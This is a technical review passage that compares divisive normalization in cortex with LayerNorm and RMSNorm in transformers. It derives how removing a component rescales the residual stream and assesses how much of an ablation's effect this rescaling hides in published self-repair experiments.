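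The six-to-one ratio of excited to suppressed units does not measure the strength of excitation relative to divisive suppression. The light drove some of the 137 excited units directly, and the counts do not separate these from units excited by their neighbours. Suppression had to come through the network, since the light could only excite. It was also easier to miss, because a neuron that hardly fires at baseline has little room to fall. The light changed baseline firing in these recordings, so they resemble the weak-stimulus case, in which the normalization equation predicts little suppression. Consistent with this, the suppression that Sato and colleagues found in mice appeared when a visual stimulus was present.

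Suppression was clearest after the light went off, when 62 of the 160 units that the light had affected fired below their baseline over roughly the next 200 milliseconds. To explain this, Avery and colleagues built a network of 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory model neurons. When its synapses acted for 100 to 200 milliseconds, inhibition that had built up during the light outlasted the excitation, and the driven neurons dipped below baseline. With synapses that acted for 5 to 10 milliseconds, they only returned to baseline. The slow network also predicted that a channel that closes faster would produce a deeper dip, and a comparison of two channels in the monkeys confirmed this. Fast synapses better matched how quickly neurons responded when the light came on, so V1 probably uses both kinds of synapse.

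Slow inhibition would also delay any release from suppression after silencing. If part of the divisor depends on inhibition that lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, the remaining neurons would stay suppressed for longer than expected from the MT time constants, and an experimenter who looked only at the first 100 milliseconds would underestimate the release.

When excitatory neurons in mouse V1 are stimulated, their positions and preferred stimuli affect whether the local circuit amplifies or suppresses the added activity. This fits the idea that L varies between groups of neurons.

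### When release outweighs lost excitation

Whether the surviving cells respond more or less seems to depend mainly on whether the silenced cells had suppressed or excited them more. In the fly, the antennal glomeruli sent the palp glomeruli some excitation, but inhibition outweighed it for nearly every odour. In the monkey, V2 and V3 contributed to the suppression of V1 from a wide area around the receptive field. Release from suppression should also outweigh lost excitation more easily when the stimulus is strong, and cooling V2 and V3 did raise V1's responses to large gratings more at high contrast than at low. Among nearby cortical neurons with similar preferences, which excite one another most, the lost excitation appears to outweigh the release from suppression.

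The high values of H that the normalization equation predicts for a strong stimulus are therefore best read as upper limits, because the prediction depends on the remaining neurons keeping all of their drive. That is least likely when an experimenter silences part of a population and then measures the rest. A downstream area that sums the responses of neurons from across V1 might come closer to the prediction, because most of those neurons would be too far from the silenced patch, or too different in tuning, to depend on it for excitation. None of the experiments above measured such a sum.

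Estimating H directly would also require knowing f, the share of the pool that was silenced, which is hard to determine with optogenetics. If the effect extends a millimetre beyond the light, neurons counted as survivors may have lost much of their activity, and an experimenter who means to silence a tenth of the pool may silence most of it. Destroying individual cells, as Peron and colleagues did, sets the number of lost cells precisely but cannot be reversed within a trial.

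Recordings made after the light turns off cannot show whether silencing some neurons releases the others from division, because the silenced neurons are active again by then. In the mouse comparison, pyramidal neurons fired above their baseline when the silencing ended, by about 10 percent after half a second of light and by more than 30 percent after four seconds, and took hundreds of milliseconds to settle. This rebound looks like a release from division, but it could come from synapses that recovered while idle, inhibitory synapses weakened by use, or changed ion concentrations.

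Most of these experiments infer the divisor from the firing of the neurons it divides. If a surviving neuron's firing does not change, its drive and divisor may have stayed the same, or both may have fallen by the same proportion. Recording inhibitory neurons helps to separate these cases, but the samples are small, and the neurons' spikes are only an indirect measure of the inhibition that reaches a surviving neuron. Recording excitatory and inhibitory currents inside the surviving neurons would distinguish the two cases, while a strong stimulus is shown and a small, known part of the pool is silenced.

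## How LayerNorm rescales the residual stream when a component is removed

In a transformer, unlike in cortex, software computes the divisor at every token position. A short derivation gives the divisor's effect on the output.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

LayerNorm began as a way to speed up training. An earlier method, batch normalization, rescales each unit's input using that input's mean and standard deviation over a batch of training examples. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (*Layer Normalization*, 2016) instead computed the mean and standard deviation across all the units of a layer for a single example. Every unit in the layer shares one divisor, and the calculation is the same in training and in use.

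In a transformer, the units are the entries of the residual stream at one token position. For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm first finds the mean μ and the scale S:

μ = (1/d) Σ_i x_i

S = √[(1/d) Σ_i (x_i − μ)²]

It then subtracts the mean from every entry, which is called centring, and divides by S. Finally, it multiplies each entry by a gain a_i and adds a bias b_i:

LayerNorm(x)_i = a_i (x_i − μ)/S + b_i

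Training sets the gains and biases, which then stay fixed. The mean and the scale depend on the token.

The vector (3, 3, −1, −1) has a mean of 1, so centring it gives (2, 2, −2, −2). Dividing by S, which is 2, gives (1, 1, −1, −1). Starting from (6, 6, −2, −2) gives the same result, because S doubles along with the centred entries. Ba and colleagues show that this holds for any rescaling of a single input. LayerNorm therefore has no counterpart to the weak-stimulus case in cortex, where the constant σ dominates the divisor. Software adds a constant to avoid dividing by zero, but it is normally far too small to matter.

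Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that LayerNorm works because it rescales its input, and that centring is dispensable. Their RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x)_i = a_i x_i / √[(1/d) Σ_j x_j²]

The root mean square of (3, 3, −1, −1) is 2.24, so RMSNorm returns (1.34, 1.34, −0.45, −0.45) before applying the gain. If the entries already average zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm give the same result, apart from the bias. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent.

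GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a LayerNorm before each attention layer, each MLP layer, and the unembedding, the matrix that produces the logits. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, uses the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks of attention and MLP and therefore 25 LayerNorms. Each LayerNorm normalizes a copy of the residual stream for the layer that follows. The stream itself is not normalized, so it remains the sum of the components' outputs. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) call this design pre-norm. In the older post-norm design, each LayerNorm normalizes the stream itself, so the final output is no longer a simple sum.

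### Folding everything except the division

Three of the four steps in LayerNorm are easy to account for, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain. Centring subtracts the same number from every entry, which removes the part of x that lies along one fixed direction, the vector of all ones. That is a linear operation, and so is multiplying each entry by its gain. The unembedding is another linear operation, and a series of linear operations can be combined, or folded, into one. The bias passes through the unembedding as a constant. The logit of token t is then

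logit_t = u_t · x / S + β_t

To get u_t, we multiply the token's row of the unembedding matrix by the gains and subtract the mean of the result. The constant β_t comes from the bias. In a model with RMSNorm, β_t is zero and we don't need to subtract the mean.

The division by S cannot be folded in, because S changes with x. But dividing by a single number gives the same result before or after the matrix multiplications, so the division can come last. The inner LayerNorms fold in the same way into the matrices that attention and MLP layers use to read the stream.

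LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any component reads the stream, so the part of the stream along the vector of ones has no effect. With that part left out, the divisor S is the length of the stream, |x|, divided by √d. The same formula holds for RMSNorm, but with that part included in the length. An ablation therefore changes the divisor by the same proportion as it changes the length of the stream.

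Batch normalization could be folded completely into the adjacent weights because, as Elhage and colleagues note, after training it divides by a stored estimate rather than one calculated from the current input. Ablating a component couldn't change that estimate, so H would be 0, as it is for a feedforward cortical divisor.

### The change in a logit

The simplest case is a component whose output reaches only the final residual stream. The last MLP layer is always such a component. In most models, it also receives the output of the heads in the last attention layer, so those heads don't qualify. They do in models such as Pythia, where the attention and MLP layers of a block work in parallel on the same input. Rushing and Nanda use such a head to derive the formula given earlier for the change in a logit.

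Let r be the final residual stream and h the head's output, and leave out the constant β_t for now. The logit is u · r/S, and the head's direct effect, DE, is u · h/S. The ablation replaces h with h′, so the stream becomes r + h′ − h and the scale becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = u · (r + h′ − h) / S′

Multiplying and dividing by S turns this into

logit′ = (S/S′) · (u · r/S) + (S/S′) · (u · (h′ − h)/S)

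The first bracketed quantity is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, measured at the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The rescaling factor g is S/S′. Suppose that the logit is 10, that the head contributes 1 of it, and that zero ablation shortens the stream enough to make g 1.048. The first term is the gain from amplifying the whole old logit, including the head's share, and equals 0.048 × 10, or +0.48. The second term is the loss of the head's contribution, and equals −1.048 because the new scale amplifies that contribution too. The logit falls by 0.57, whereas it would fall by 1 with a frozen divisor. The other components' contribution rises from 9 to 9.43.

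The first term acts on the full logit and the second on only one head's share of it, so a g only slightly above 1 can outweigh the loss. The two terms cancel when q, the head's share of the logit, equals 1 − 1/g, which is 4.6 percent when g is 1.048. Ablating a head that supplies less than this raises the logit.

In a model with LayerNorm, the first term should strictly be (S/S′ − 1)(logit − β_t), because the final division doesn't act on the constant β_t. Rushing and Nanda leave β_t out of their derivation. The formula is exact for RMSNorm, which has no bias.

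### Length and angle

Zero ablation removes the component's output, c, from the stream. How much this shortens the stream depends on the length of c and on its direction. Let ρ be the length of c divided by the length of the stream, and let θ be the angle between them. By the law of cosines,

g = 1 / √(1 − 2ρ cos θ + ρ²)

If c is at right angles to the rest of the stream, Pythagoras' theorem gives the simpler formula g = 1/√(1 − ρ²). Here cos θ equals ρ, not zero, because θ is the angle between c and the whole stream, which includes c.

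| Direction of c | ρ | cos θ | q | g | Logit left | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to the rest of the stream | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.005 | 0.905 | 0.05 |
| At right angles to the rest of the stream | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.048 | 0.943 | 0.43 |
| At right angles to the rest of the stream | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1.048 | 1.027 | 2.4 |
| Partly along the stream | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.125 | 1.013 | 1.1 |
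| At right angles to the whole stream | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.958 | 0.862 | −0.38 |
| Partly against the stream | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.818 | −0.82 |

The first two rows differ only in the length of c. Tripling ρ makes H about nine times as large, because the shortening depends on ρ² when c is at right angles to the rest of the stream. Rescaling therefore hides hardly any of a 10 percent loss when the component is a tenth as long as the stream, but almost half when it is three-tenths as long. The larger value is plausible, since Rushing and Nanda find that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by about 5 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.31 if the head's output is at right angles to the rest.

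In the third row, the component has the same length but supplies only 2 percent of the logit. Ablating it raises the logit by 2.7 percent, even though its contribution was positive.

Removing the component lengthens the stream when cos θ is less than ρ/2, so g falls below 1 even for a component at right angles to the whole stream. Such a component can exist only if others partly cancel what it writes, and removing it leaves their output unopposed. The effect is stronger in the last row, where the component points partly against the stream. There, the ablation removes 10 percent of the logit and LayerNorm then shrinks the rest, for a total loss of 18 percent.

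### The part of a change that LayerNorm hides

A small change to the residual stream has two parts. The part parallel to the stream changes its length, which LayerNorm's division undoes. The part at right angles to the stream changes its direction but barely changes its length, so it passes through to the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the normalized vector always lies on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), so removing a component can only move the vector across that surface.

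The derivative expresses the same rule. Zhang and Sennrich derived a matrix to study how RMSNorm affects training, and the matrix also describes how the normalized vector responds to a small change in its input. Before the gain, it is

(1/RMS) · (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and r̂ is the stream scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying a vector by r̂r̂ᵀ gives the part that lies along the stream, so multiplying by I − r̂r̂ᵀ removes that part and keeps the rest. To first order, LayerNorm therefore hides only the part of a change that lies along the stream, and it hides that part completely.

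The part of a removed component that lies along the stream has length ρ cos θ relative to the stream. If the divisor were frozen, removing the component would reduce the logit by a fraction q. The rule instead predicts a drop of q − ρ cos θ, so LayerNorm hides about ρ cos θ/q of the loss.

This approximation is good for small changes but can be poor for removing a whole component. In the second row of the table, ρ cos θ is 0.09 and q is 0.1, so the rule predicts an H of 0.9. Reducing the component by a tenth gives 0.86, but removing it completely gives only 0.43. As the component shrinks, the stream turns away from it, so a smaller share of what remains of the component lies along the stream. The last part to be removed is at right angles to the stream, so LayerNorm hides none of its loss. LayerNorm may therefore hide a larger share of the effect when experimenters weaken a component than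 when they delete it.

Components that each write only a small part of the stream can still have a high H. Suppose that 100 components write vectors of equal length and contribute equally to a logit, so that q is 0.01 for each. The result of ablating one of them depends on how far their vectors point the same way:

| Cosine of the angle between any two components | g | H |
|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 1.0001 | 0.01 |
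| 0 | 1.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1 |

If the components are at right angles to one another, the division hides half of the loss. This fraction would be close to half for almost any number of components, because g − 1 and q shrink together as the number grows. H rises close to 1 if the components tend slightly to point the same way, since each then overlaps a little with all 99 others, and it falls almost to zero if they tend slightly to cancel.

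Real components differ greatly in length and in what they contribute to a given token, so these figures are only a baseline. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components are often correlated, especially on tokens where the ablated head strongly favours the right answer and other components probably do too. This correlation raises g on those tokens, but the head also supplies more of the logit there, which raises q and lowers H.

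### What the final LayerNorm cannot do

The final LayerNorm divides the whole stream by one number, so a fall in S multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from the constants β_t. Moving from the frozen scale to the new one therefore keeps the tokens in the same order, except that β_t could reorder two that are almost tied. Any other change in order has to come from the change in direct effects.

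The rescaling does change the model's confidence. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and g widens every difference. If the right token's logit is 2 higher than that of the only other likely token, its probability is 0.881. A g of 1.05 widens the difference to 2.1 and raises the probability to 0.891.

Rescaling also widens the gap when the right token is behind. Suppose the ablation leaves the right token at 8 and a rival at 9 before any rescaling. A g of 1.05 raises them to 8.4 and 9.45. The right token has regained 0.4 logits, which counts as self-repair, but its probability against the rival falls from 0.269 to 0.259. Judged by the right token's logit alone, the model can therefore appear to have partly recovered when its prediction has become slightly worse.

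The readout thus determines how much the final LayerNorm can hide. If an experimenter measures how often the model's top choice is correct, the rescaling hides essentially nothing, because it does not change the top choice. The rescaling can affect a readout based on a single logit, a difference between logits or a probability.

Some neurons seem to work mainly through the divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes entropy neurons, which write vectors that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so their direct effect on every token is about zero. They lengthen or shorten the stream before the final LayerNorm, which regulates the model's confidence without changing the ranking of its predictions. If such a neuron's output has a ρ of 0.3 and is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, ablating it multiplies every logit by 1.048. H is not useful here because q is zero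 and there is no expected loss to hide.

### Inner LayerNorms

Ablating an earlier component also changes what later layers read and write. The algebra for the final LayerNorm still works if ΔDE includes the changes in the direct effects of all later components:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (ΔDE of the ablated component + ΔDE of later components)

Rushing and Nanda use this kind of split to separate the self-repair due to later heads and MLP layers from the part due to the final LayerNorm. But rescaling can also contribute to the changes in later components, because the residual stream passes through a separate LayerNorm before entering each layer.

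These inner LayerNorms can have a larger g than the final one. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier findings that the stream's length grows exponentially across layers. Suppose an early component writes a vector of length 3, at right angles to everything else in the stream, and the stream then has a length of 10. At the next LayerNorm, ρ is 0.3 and g is 1.048. If the stream's length has reached 60 by the final LayerNorm, ρ is only 0.05 there and g is 1.001.

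The computation after an inner LayerNorm is also nonlinear. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalized stream, adds a bias, and applies a function that is close to zero for negative inputs. If the weighted sum is 1.00 and the bias is −1.02, the neuron is almost off. A g of 1.05 raises the weighted sum to 1.05, so the total becomes positive and the neuron starts writing its own vector to the stream. That vector can favour some tokens over others and so change their order.

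Ablation can change attention scores by more than a factor of g. A head scores each position it might read by multiplying a query, computed from the current position, with that position's key. If an ablation shortens the stream by the same proportion everywhere, the query and key each grow by a factor of g, so the score grows by a factor of about g². With a g of 1.05, a difference of 2 between two scores becomes about 2.2. If there are only these two positions, the better match's share of attention rises from 0.88 to 0.90. If the ablation affects only some positions, only the keys there grow, so the head may shift its attention towards or away from those positions.

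A network can do all of its nonlinear computation by normalizing. In the toy models of *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, some points jump from one side of a circle to the other as the weights change, because a vector close to zero can reverse direction by moving very little. Removing one component is unlikely to bring a residual stream with hundreds of entries that close to zero, so after an ablation, an inner LayerNorm should usually rescale the next layer's input only moderately.

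The inner divisors also make it hard to compare components whose contributions take different routes, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Only the final LayerNorm divides a direct effect, but an effect that runs through a later layer is also divided by that layer's LayerNorm, with a different S. A single H for the final LayerNorm does not account for these inner divisors.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

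The geometry so far applies when the ablation writes nothing in place of the component. Mean and resample ablation write a substitute vector, which can restore part of the stream's length.

Suppose the stream has a length of 1 and the head's output is the sum of its average, m, and a part that varies with the input, v. Suppose also that m has a squared length of 0.05 and is at right angles to v and to the rest of the stream, and that v has a squared length of 0.04. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only v. Resample ablation keeps m and replaces v with the varying part of the head's output on an unrelated text, which has the same length as v but is at right angles to everything else.

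| Replacement | g if v is at right angles to the rest | g if v leans towards the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.048 | 1.085 |
| Mean | 1.021 | 1.054 |
| Resample | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the second column of values, the cosine between v and the rest of the stream is about 0.16. Resample ablation causes no rescaling in the first column because the replacement adds as much length as removing v takes away. In the second column, the original v had added extra length by pointing partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and its replacement doesn't. Rushing and Nanda give this as a likely reason why S usually falls even under resample ablation, at least on tokens where the head has a large direct effect.

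They also found that zero ablation of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit on inputs where the head had supported that token. Since only the final LayerNorm comes after that head, the rise must come from the rescaling. They recommend either holding the LayerNorm scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

For one last-layer head in the smallest GPT-2, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. A head that writes very little on most texts would produce this result, because its average output and its output on an unrelated text would both be close to zero.

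The replacement also changes the expected loss, because mean ablation keeps the contribution of the head's average output to the logit. Resample ablation keeps that contribution only on average, over many replacement texts.

Ahmad and colleagues put these differences on a scale of doses, using pairs of statements that are alike except that one is true and the other false. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. A dose of −1 sets it to its activation on the other statement. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero while the model reads the true statement is a dose of −2, well beyond a full reversal of the signal. Setting it to an average of 1.5 over many texts is a dose of −0.5. With resampling,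 the dose depends on the text that supplies the replacement.

The dose doesn't determine the rescaling, because the change in S depends on the length of the vector the neuron wrote and on its angle to the stream. If the same neuron's activations were 13 and 11, setting it to zero would be a dose of −12, and setting it to 11 would still be a dose of −1. Zero ablation would then remove a vector more than four times as long as before, although the neuron's activations for the true and the false statement would still differ by only 2. The ablation could greatly change the model's confidence in its prediction for reasons that have little to do with the information the experimenter wanted to remove.

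## How much of an ablation LayerNorm hides in language models

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a simple language task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this prediction to a few attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and found that later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one.

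Both studies attributed the compensation to changes in later components. Rushing and Nanda found evidence that the final LayerNorm contributes as well, though they had also expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair.

### Ablating one head at a time

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the text collection used to train it. They resample-ablated each attention head separately and compared the logit of the correct next token before and after. For many heads, the average logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer, where only the final LayerNorm can compensate.

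The pattern also appeared in smaller Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens on which the head has little effect. In most comparisons, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

The repair was incomplete and uneven. In plots of 5,000 tokens for each of several Pythia-410M heads, two heads looked self-repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For another head with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

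To find out whether the LayerNorm scale S falls after an ablation, they examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that showed the effect well. Again they used the top 2 percent of tokens from a million:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which S fell |
|---|---|
| Its output on an unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Its average output | 98.75% |
| Zeros | 100% |

Zeros lower S most reliably because they restore none of the lost length. The percentages show only the direction of the change, but even a small fall in S can matter. Rushing and Nanda usually count a direct effect as significant when it exceeds 1 logit, and direct effects rarely reach 4. A g of 1.02 adds 0.2 logits to a 10-logit gap, a fifth of a 1-logit direct effect.

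### What "around 30 percent" means

Rushing and Nanda then separated the final LayerNorm's contribution to each head's self-repair from the contributions of later heads and MLP layers. If X is the correct token's logit after the ablation with the final divisor frozen, LayerNorm's contribution is (g − 1)X.

For a last-layer head in a model like Pythia, the LayerNorm part is the loss that rescaling hides. The head's output from an unrelated text usually has almost no direct effect on the correct token, so the expected loss is close to the head's original direct effect. The hidden fraction, H, is therefore the LayerNorm part divided by that direct effect.

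They calculated this ratio for every selected token and found that LayerNorm accounts for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. A small change in scale is enough to produce this. If a head supplies 1 logit out of 10, a g of 1.033 gives an H of 0.3.

However, they clipped the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Without clipping, tokens with a tiny direct effect can give enormous percentages that swamp the rest. But once the values are clipped, very different results can have the same average. Here are three made-up sets of ten tokens:

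| H on the ten tokens | Average without clipping | Average with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on all ten | 30% | 30% |
| 3 on three tokens, 0 on seven | 90% | 30% |
| 1.5 on three tokens, −0.5 on seven | 10% | 30% |

In the first set, LayerNorm always hides a moderate part of the loss. In the other two, it hides more than the whole loss on a few tokens and none on the rest. The clipped average can't distinguish between these situations. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge in an appendix that the figure could mean LayerNorm's repair exceeds the head's direct effect in 30 percent of cases.

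The paper also describes the figure in two other ways, which are not equivalent. In the results it is a share of the direct effect, but in the introduction and discussion it is a share of the self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.4, so the self-repair is 0.6. Thirty percent of the direct effect is 0.3, or half of the self-repair, while thirty percent of the self-repair is 0.18. The calculation divides by the direct effect, so the wording in the results is accurate.

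Rushing and Nanda recommend treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. It covers only tokens on which the head is unusually active. It also leaves out the inner LayerNorms, whose effects the method counts as contributions from later heads and MLP layers.

### Freezing the scale in GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* returns to the name movers and tests whether rescaling could account for the apparent backup heads. The readout is the margin between the logits of the right name and the competing name. The experimenters replaced the outputs of the three main name movers with zeros and measured how much the heads contributed directly to the margin:

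| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers supplied nearly the whole margin, yet removing them lowered it by only 0.28 logits, to 2.29. Rescaling alone could not have kept the drop that small. With the name movers removed and every other component unchanged, about 0.05 logits of the margin would remain. The final LayerNorm would need a g of about 40 to raise that to 2.29, compared with about 1.05 for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

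Rescaling also doesn't fit the changes in the separate rows. The direct contributions are computed with each run's own scale, so they already include any amplification. A g of 1.05 would raise the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 0.60 and push the other heads' from −0.77 to −0.81. The backups' contribution actually tripled, and the other heads' contribution switched from against the right name to in favor of it. These other heads account for about as much of the recovery as the documented backups do.

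Rescaling could still amplify the margin after the backups have restored it. If g were 1.05, rescaling would account for about 0.11 of the final 2.29 logits, or 4 percent of what the name movers had supplied. This is much less than 30 percent, probably in part because Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of a single token, which rescaling multiplies as a whole. The difference between the logits of two plausible names is much smaller than a typical large logit, so rescaling adds less to it.

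*Conditional Co-Ablation* mainly presents a way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance. The method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed. A head's score is how much its effect on the model's whole output distribution grows from the first ablation to the second. A backup head should have a small effect in the intact model and a larger one when the name movers are gone.

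LayerNorm could distort these scores. If removing the name movers reduced the residual stream's norm, heads with no backup role would also seem to become more important. To rule this out, the experimenters repeated the test with every LayerNorm's denominator frozen.

| | Normal LayerNorm | Frozen denominators |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, documented backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth, other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |
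| AUC for detecting backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |

The backups kept 0.81 of their growth, so most of it did not depend on rescaling. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, and guessing would give 0.5. Freezing the denominators raised the AUC because the other heads' scores fell further than the backups' did. Some of these other heads probably act through the name movers. If so, they should matter less once the name movers are gone, but amplification could have hidden that drop.

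The 19 percent of growth that disappeared is not an estimate of H, because the score squares each head's effect on the output. If the head had no effect in the intact model, 19 percent less growth corresponds to an effect about 10 percent smaller. The test also froze the inner LayerNorms, whose contribution is not included in Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent.

With normal LayerNorm, detection was better when the experimenters replaced outputs with averages (0.974) or with outputs from other inputs (0.961) than with zeros (0.941). Zero ablation tends to disturb the scale most, so rescaling may explain part of the difference. But the replacements also remove different amounts of information, and this comparison can't separate the two causes.

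### Reversing a signal instead of deleting it

Ahmad and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about LayerNorm. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and measured the margin between the average logits of words such as "true" and words such as "false". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the effect on this margin.

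They varied the core's dose from +1 (unchanged) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (fully reversed) and beyond, and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. These units were single neurons or directions in which attention heads and MLP layers write. Between +1 and −1, the contributions followed an approximately straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for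 their links to words about truth and falsity.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own contribution of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. It lowers the margin by 2.95 logits in the intact model and by 1.79 at dose 0. Deleting the core's signal would therefore make the margin fall less than expected, but only because this neuron would lower it by 1.16 logits less.

Could such changes come from LayerNorm? If only the final divisor changed, a unit that contributed E₀ in the intact model would contribute gE₀ after the intervention, so rescaling would explain a change of (g − 1)E₀. Ahmad and colleagues compared this prediction with the measured change for one counterweight in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model. They made 12 comparisons, including these four:

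| Model and statements | Dose | g | E₀ | Measured change | Change predicted by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, false | −1 | 1.080 | −0.72 | +1.33 | −0.057 |
| Gemma, true | −7 | 0.926 | −1.42 | +2.64 | +0.105 |
| Llama, true | −7 | 1.157 | −0.04 | +0.21 | −0.006 |
| Qwen, true | −7 | 0.890 | −2.86 | +6.94 | +0.315 |

Rescaling predicted the wrong direction in half of the 12 comparisons and never explained more than 4.5 percent of the change. In the intact model, all three neurons' contributions counted against the right verdict. Amplification would have strengthened that effect, but it weakened and eventually reversed, and multiplying by a positive number can't reverse a contribution's sign.

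The 4.5 percent comes from the Qwen row, where g was below 1. The residual stream had become longer, and the larger divisor slightly weakened the neuron's opposition, so the figure is not a small version of the masking that Rushing and Nanda found. A dose of −7 is also far outside the core's normal range of activations.

### Why the two results are compatible

Deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, but reversing its signal may not. Suppose the stream has length 1 and the core writes a vector of length 0.3 at right angles to everything else. Deleting that vector gives g = 1.048, as before. Reversing it leaves the length at 1, so g = 1. Reversing it and doubling its size lengthens the stream to 1.127 and gives g = 0.89.

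Real interventions don't follow this calculation exactly, because later components also change their outputs. But it still explains why strong doses can lower g, as they did for true statements in Gemma and Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit does not transfer to deletion, "where the mediator is real and must be controlled", and they keep the frozen denominator as a control for deletion experiments.

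The two papers also measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measure how much rescaling adds to a token's entire logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measure how much it changes one unit's contribution. At a dose of −1, Gemma's margin on false statements was still 2.80 logits in favour of the right answer. Dividing by g (1.080) gives 2.59, so rescaling supplied about 0.21 logits, ignoring Gemma's limit on its final logits. In the same runs, the change predicted from rescaling for the single counterweight was −0.057.

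The published margins also allow a rough estimate of H for a reversed signal. In Qwen, the margin on false statements fell from 11.86 to 7.16 at a dose of −1, where g was 1.024. With the final divisor frozen, it would have fallen to about 6.99. Rescaling therefore reduced the expected loss of 4.87 by 0.17, which gives an H of about 0.03. On true statements g was 0.996, so rescaling hid nothing.

These values are well below 0.3 because of both the kind of intervention and the importance of the neurons chosen. The core supplies a far larger share of the margin than one attention head usually supplies of a logit, and for the same g, a larger share means a lower H.

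### Removing most of a vector's length

In the cases so far, g stays fairly close to 1. It can be much larger when a few entries of the residual stream are far larger in magnitude than the rest. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied such entries in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute and stores the earlier text in a fixed-size memory. In these models, very large entries recur at certain tokens, often the first one, just before an ordinary attention layer. In that layer, later tokens attend disproportionately to these tokens. In one case that the researchers traced in detail, the same layer then largely cancels the entry.

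Suppose 4 of a vector's 1,024 entries are 100 and the rest are 1. Setting those four to zero reduces the vector's length from about 203 to 32, so the next RMSNorm makes every remaining entry more than six times as large as it would have been without the ablation. An attention layer has probably never received such an input in training, so the rescaling could cause damage instead of hiding it.

Su and colleagues deleted the four largest entries at the first token before every ordinary attention layer. Average accuracy across six models and ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Accuracy fell most on tasks that required finding a fact in a text. On the worst affected of these, it fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent, whereas on a test of everyday physical reasoning it fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent. In two of the models, performance stayed near normal when they deleted four random entries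 instead.

Freezing the RMSNorm denominator keeps the divisor from collapsing, but Su and colleagues report that substantial losses remained. The large entries must therefore matter for some other reason too, perhaps because they mark where later tokens should attend. Freezing also has a side effect, because it would leave the vector in the example at only 16 percent of its usual length. After so large a change, the next layer receives an unusual input whether the divisor is normal or frozen, so the difference between the two runs is hard to interpret as a hidden loss.

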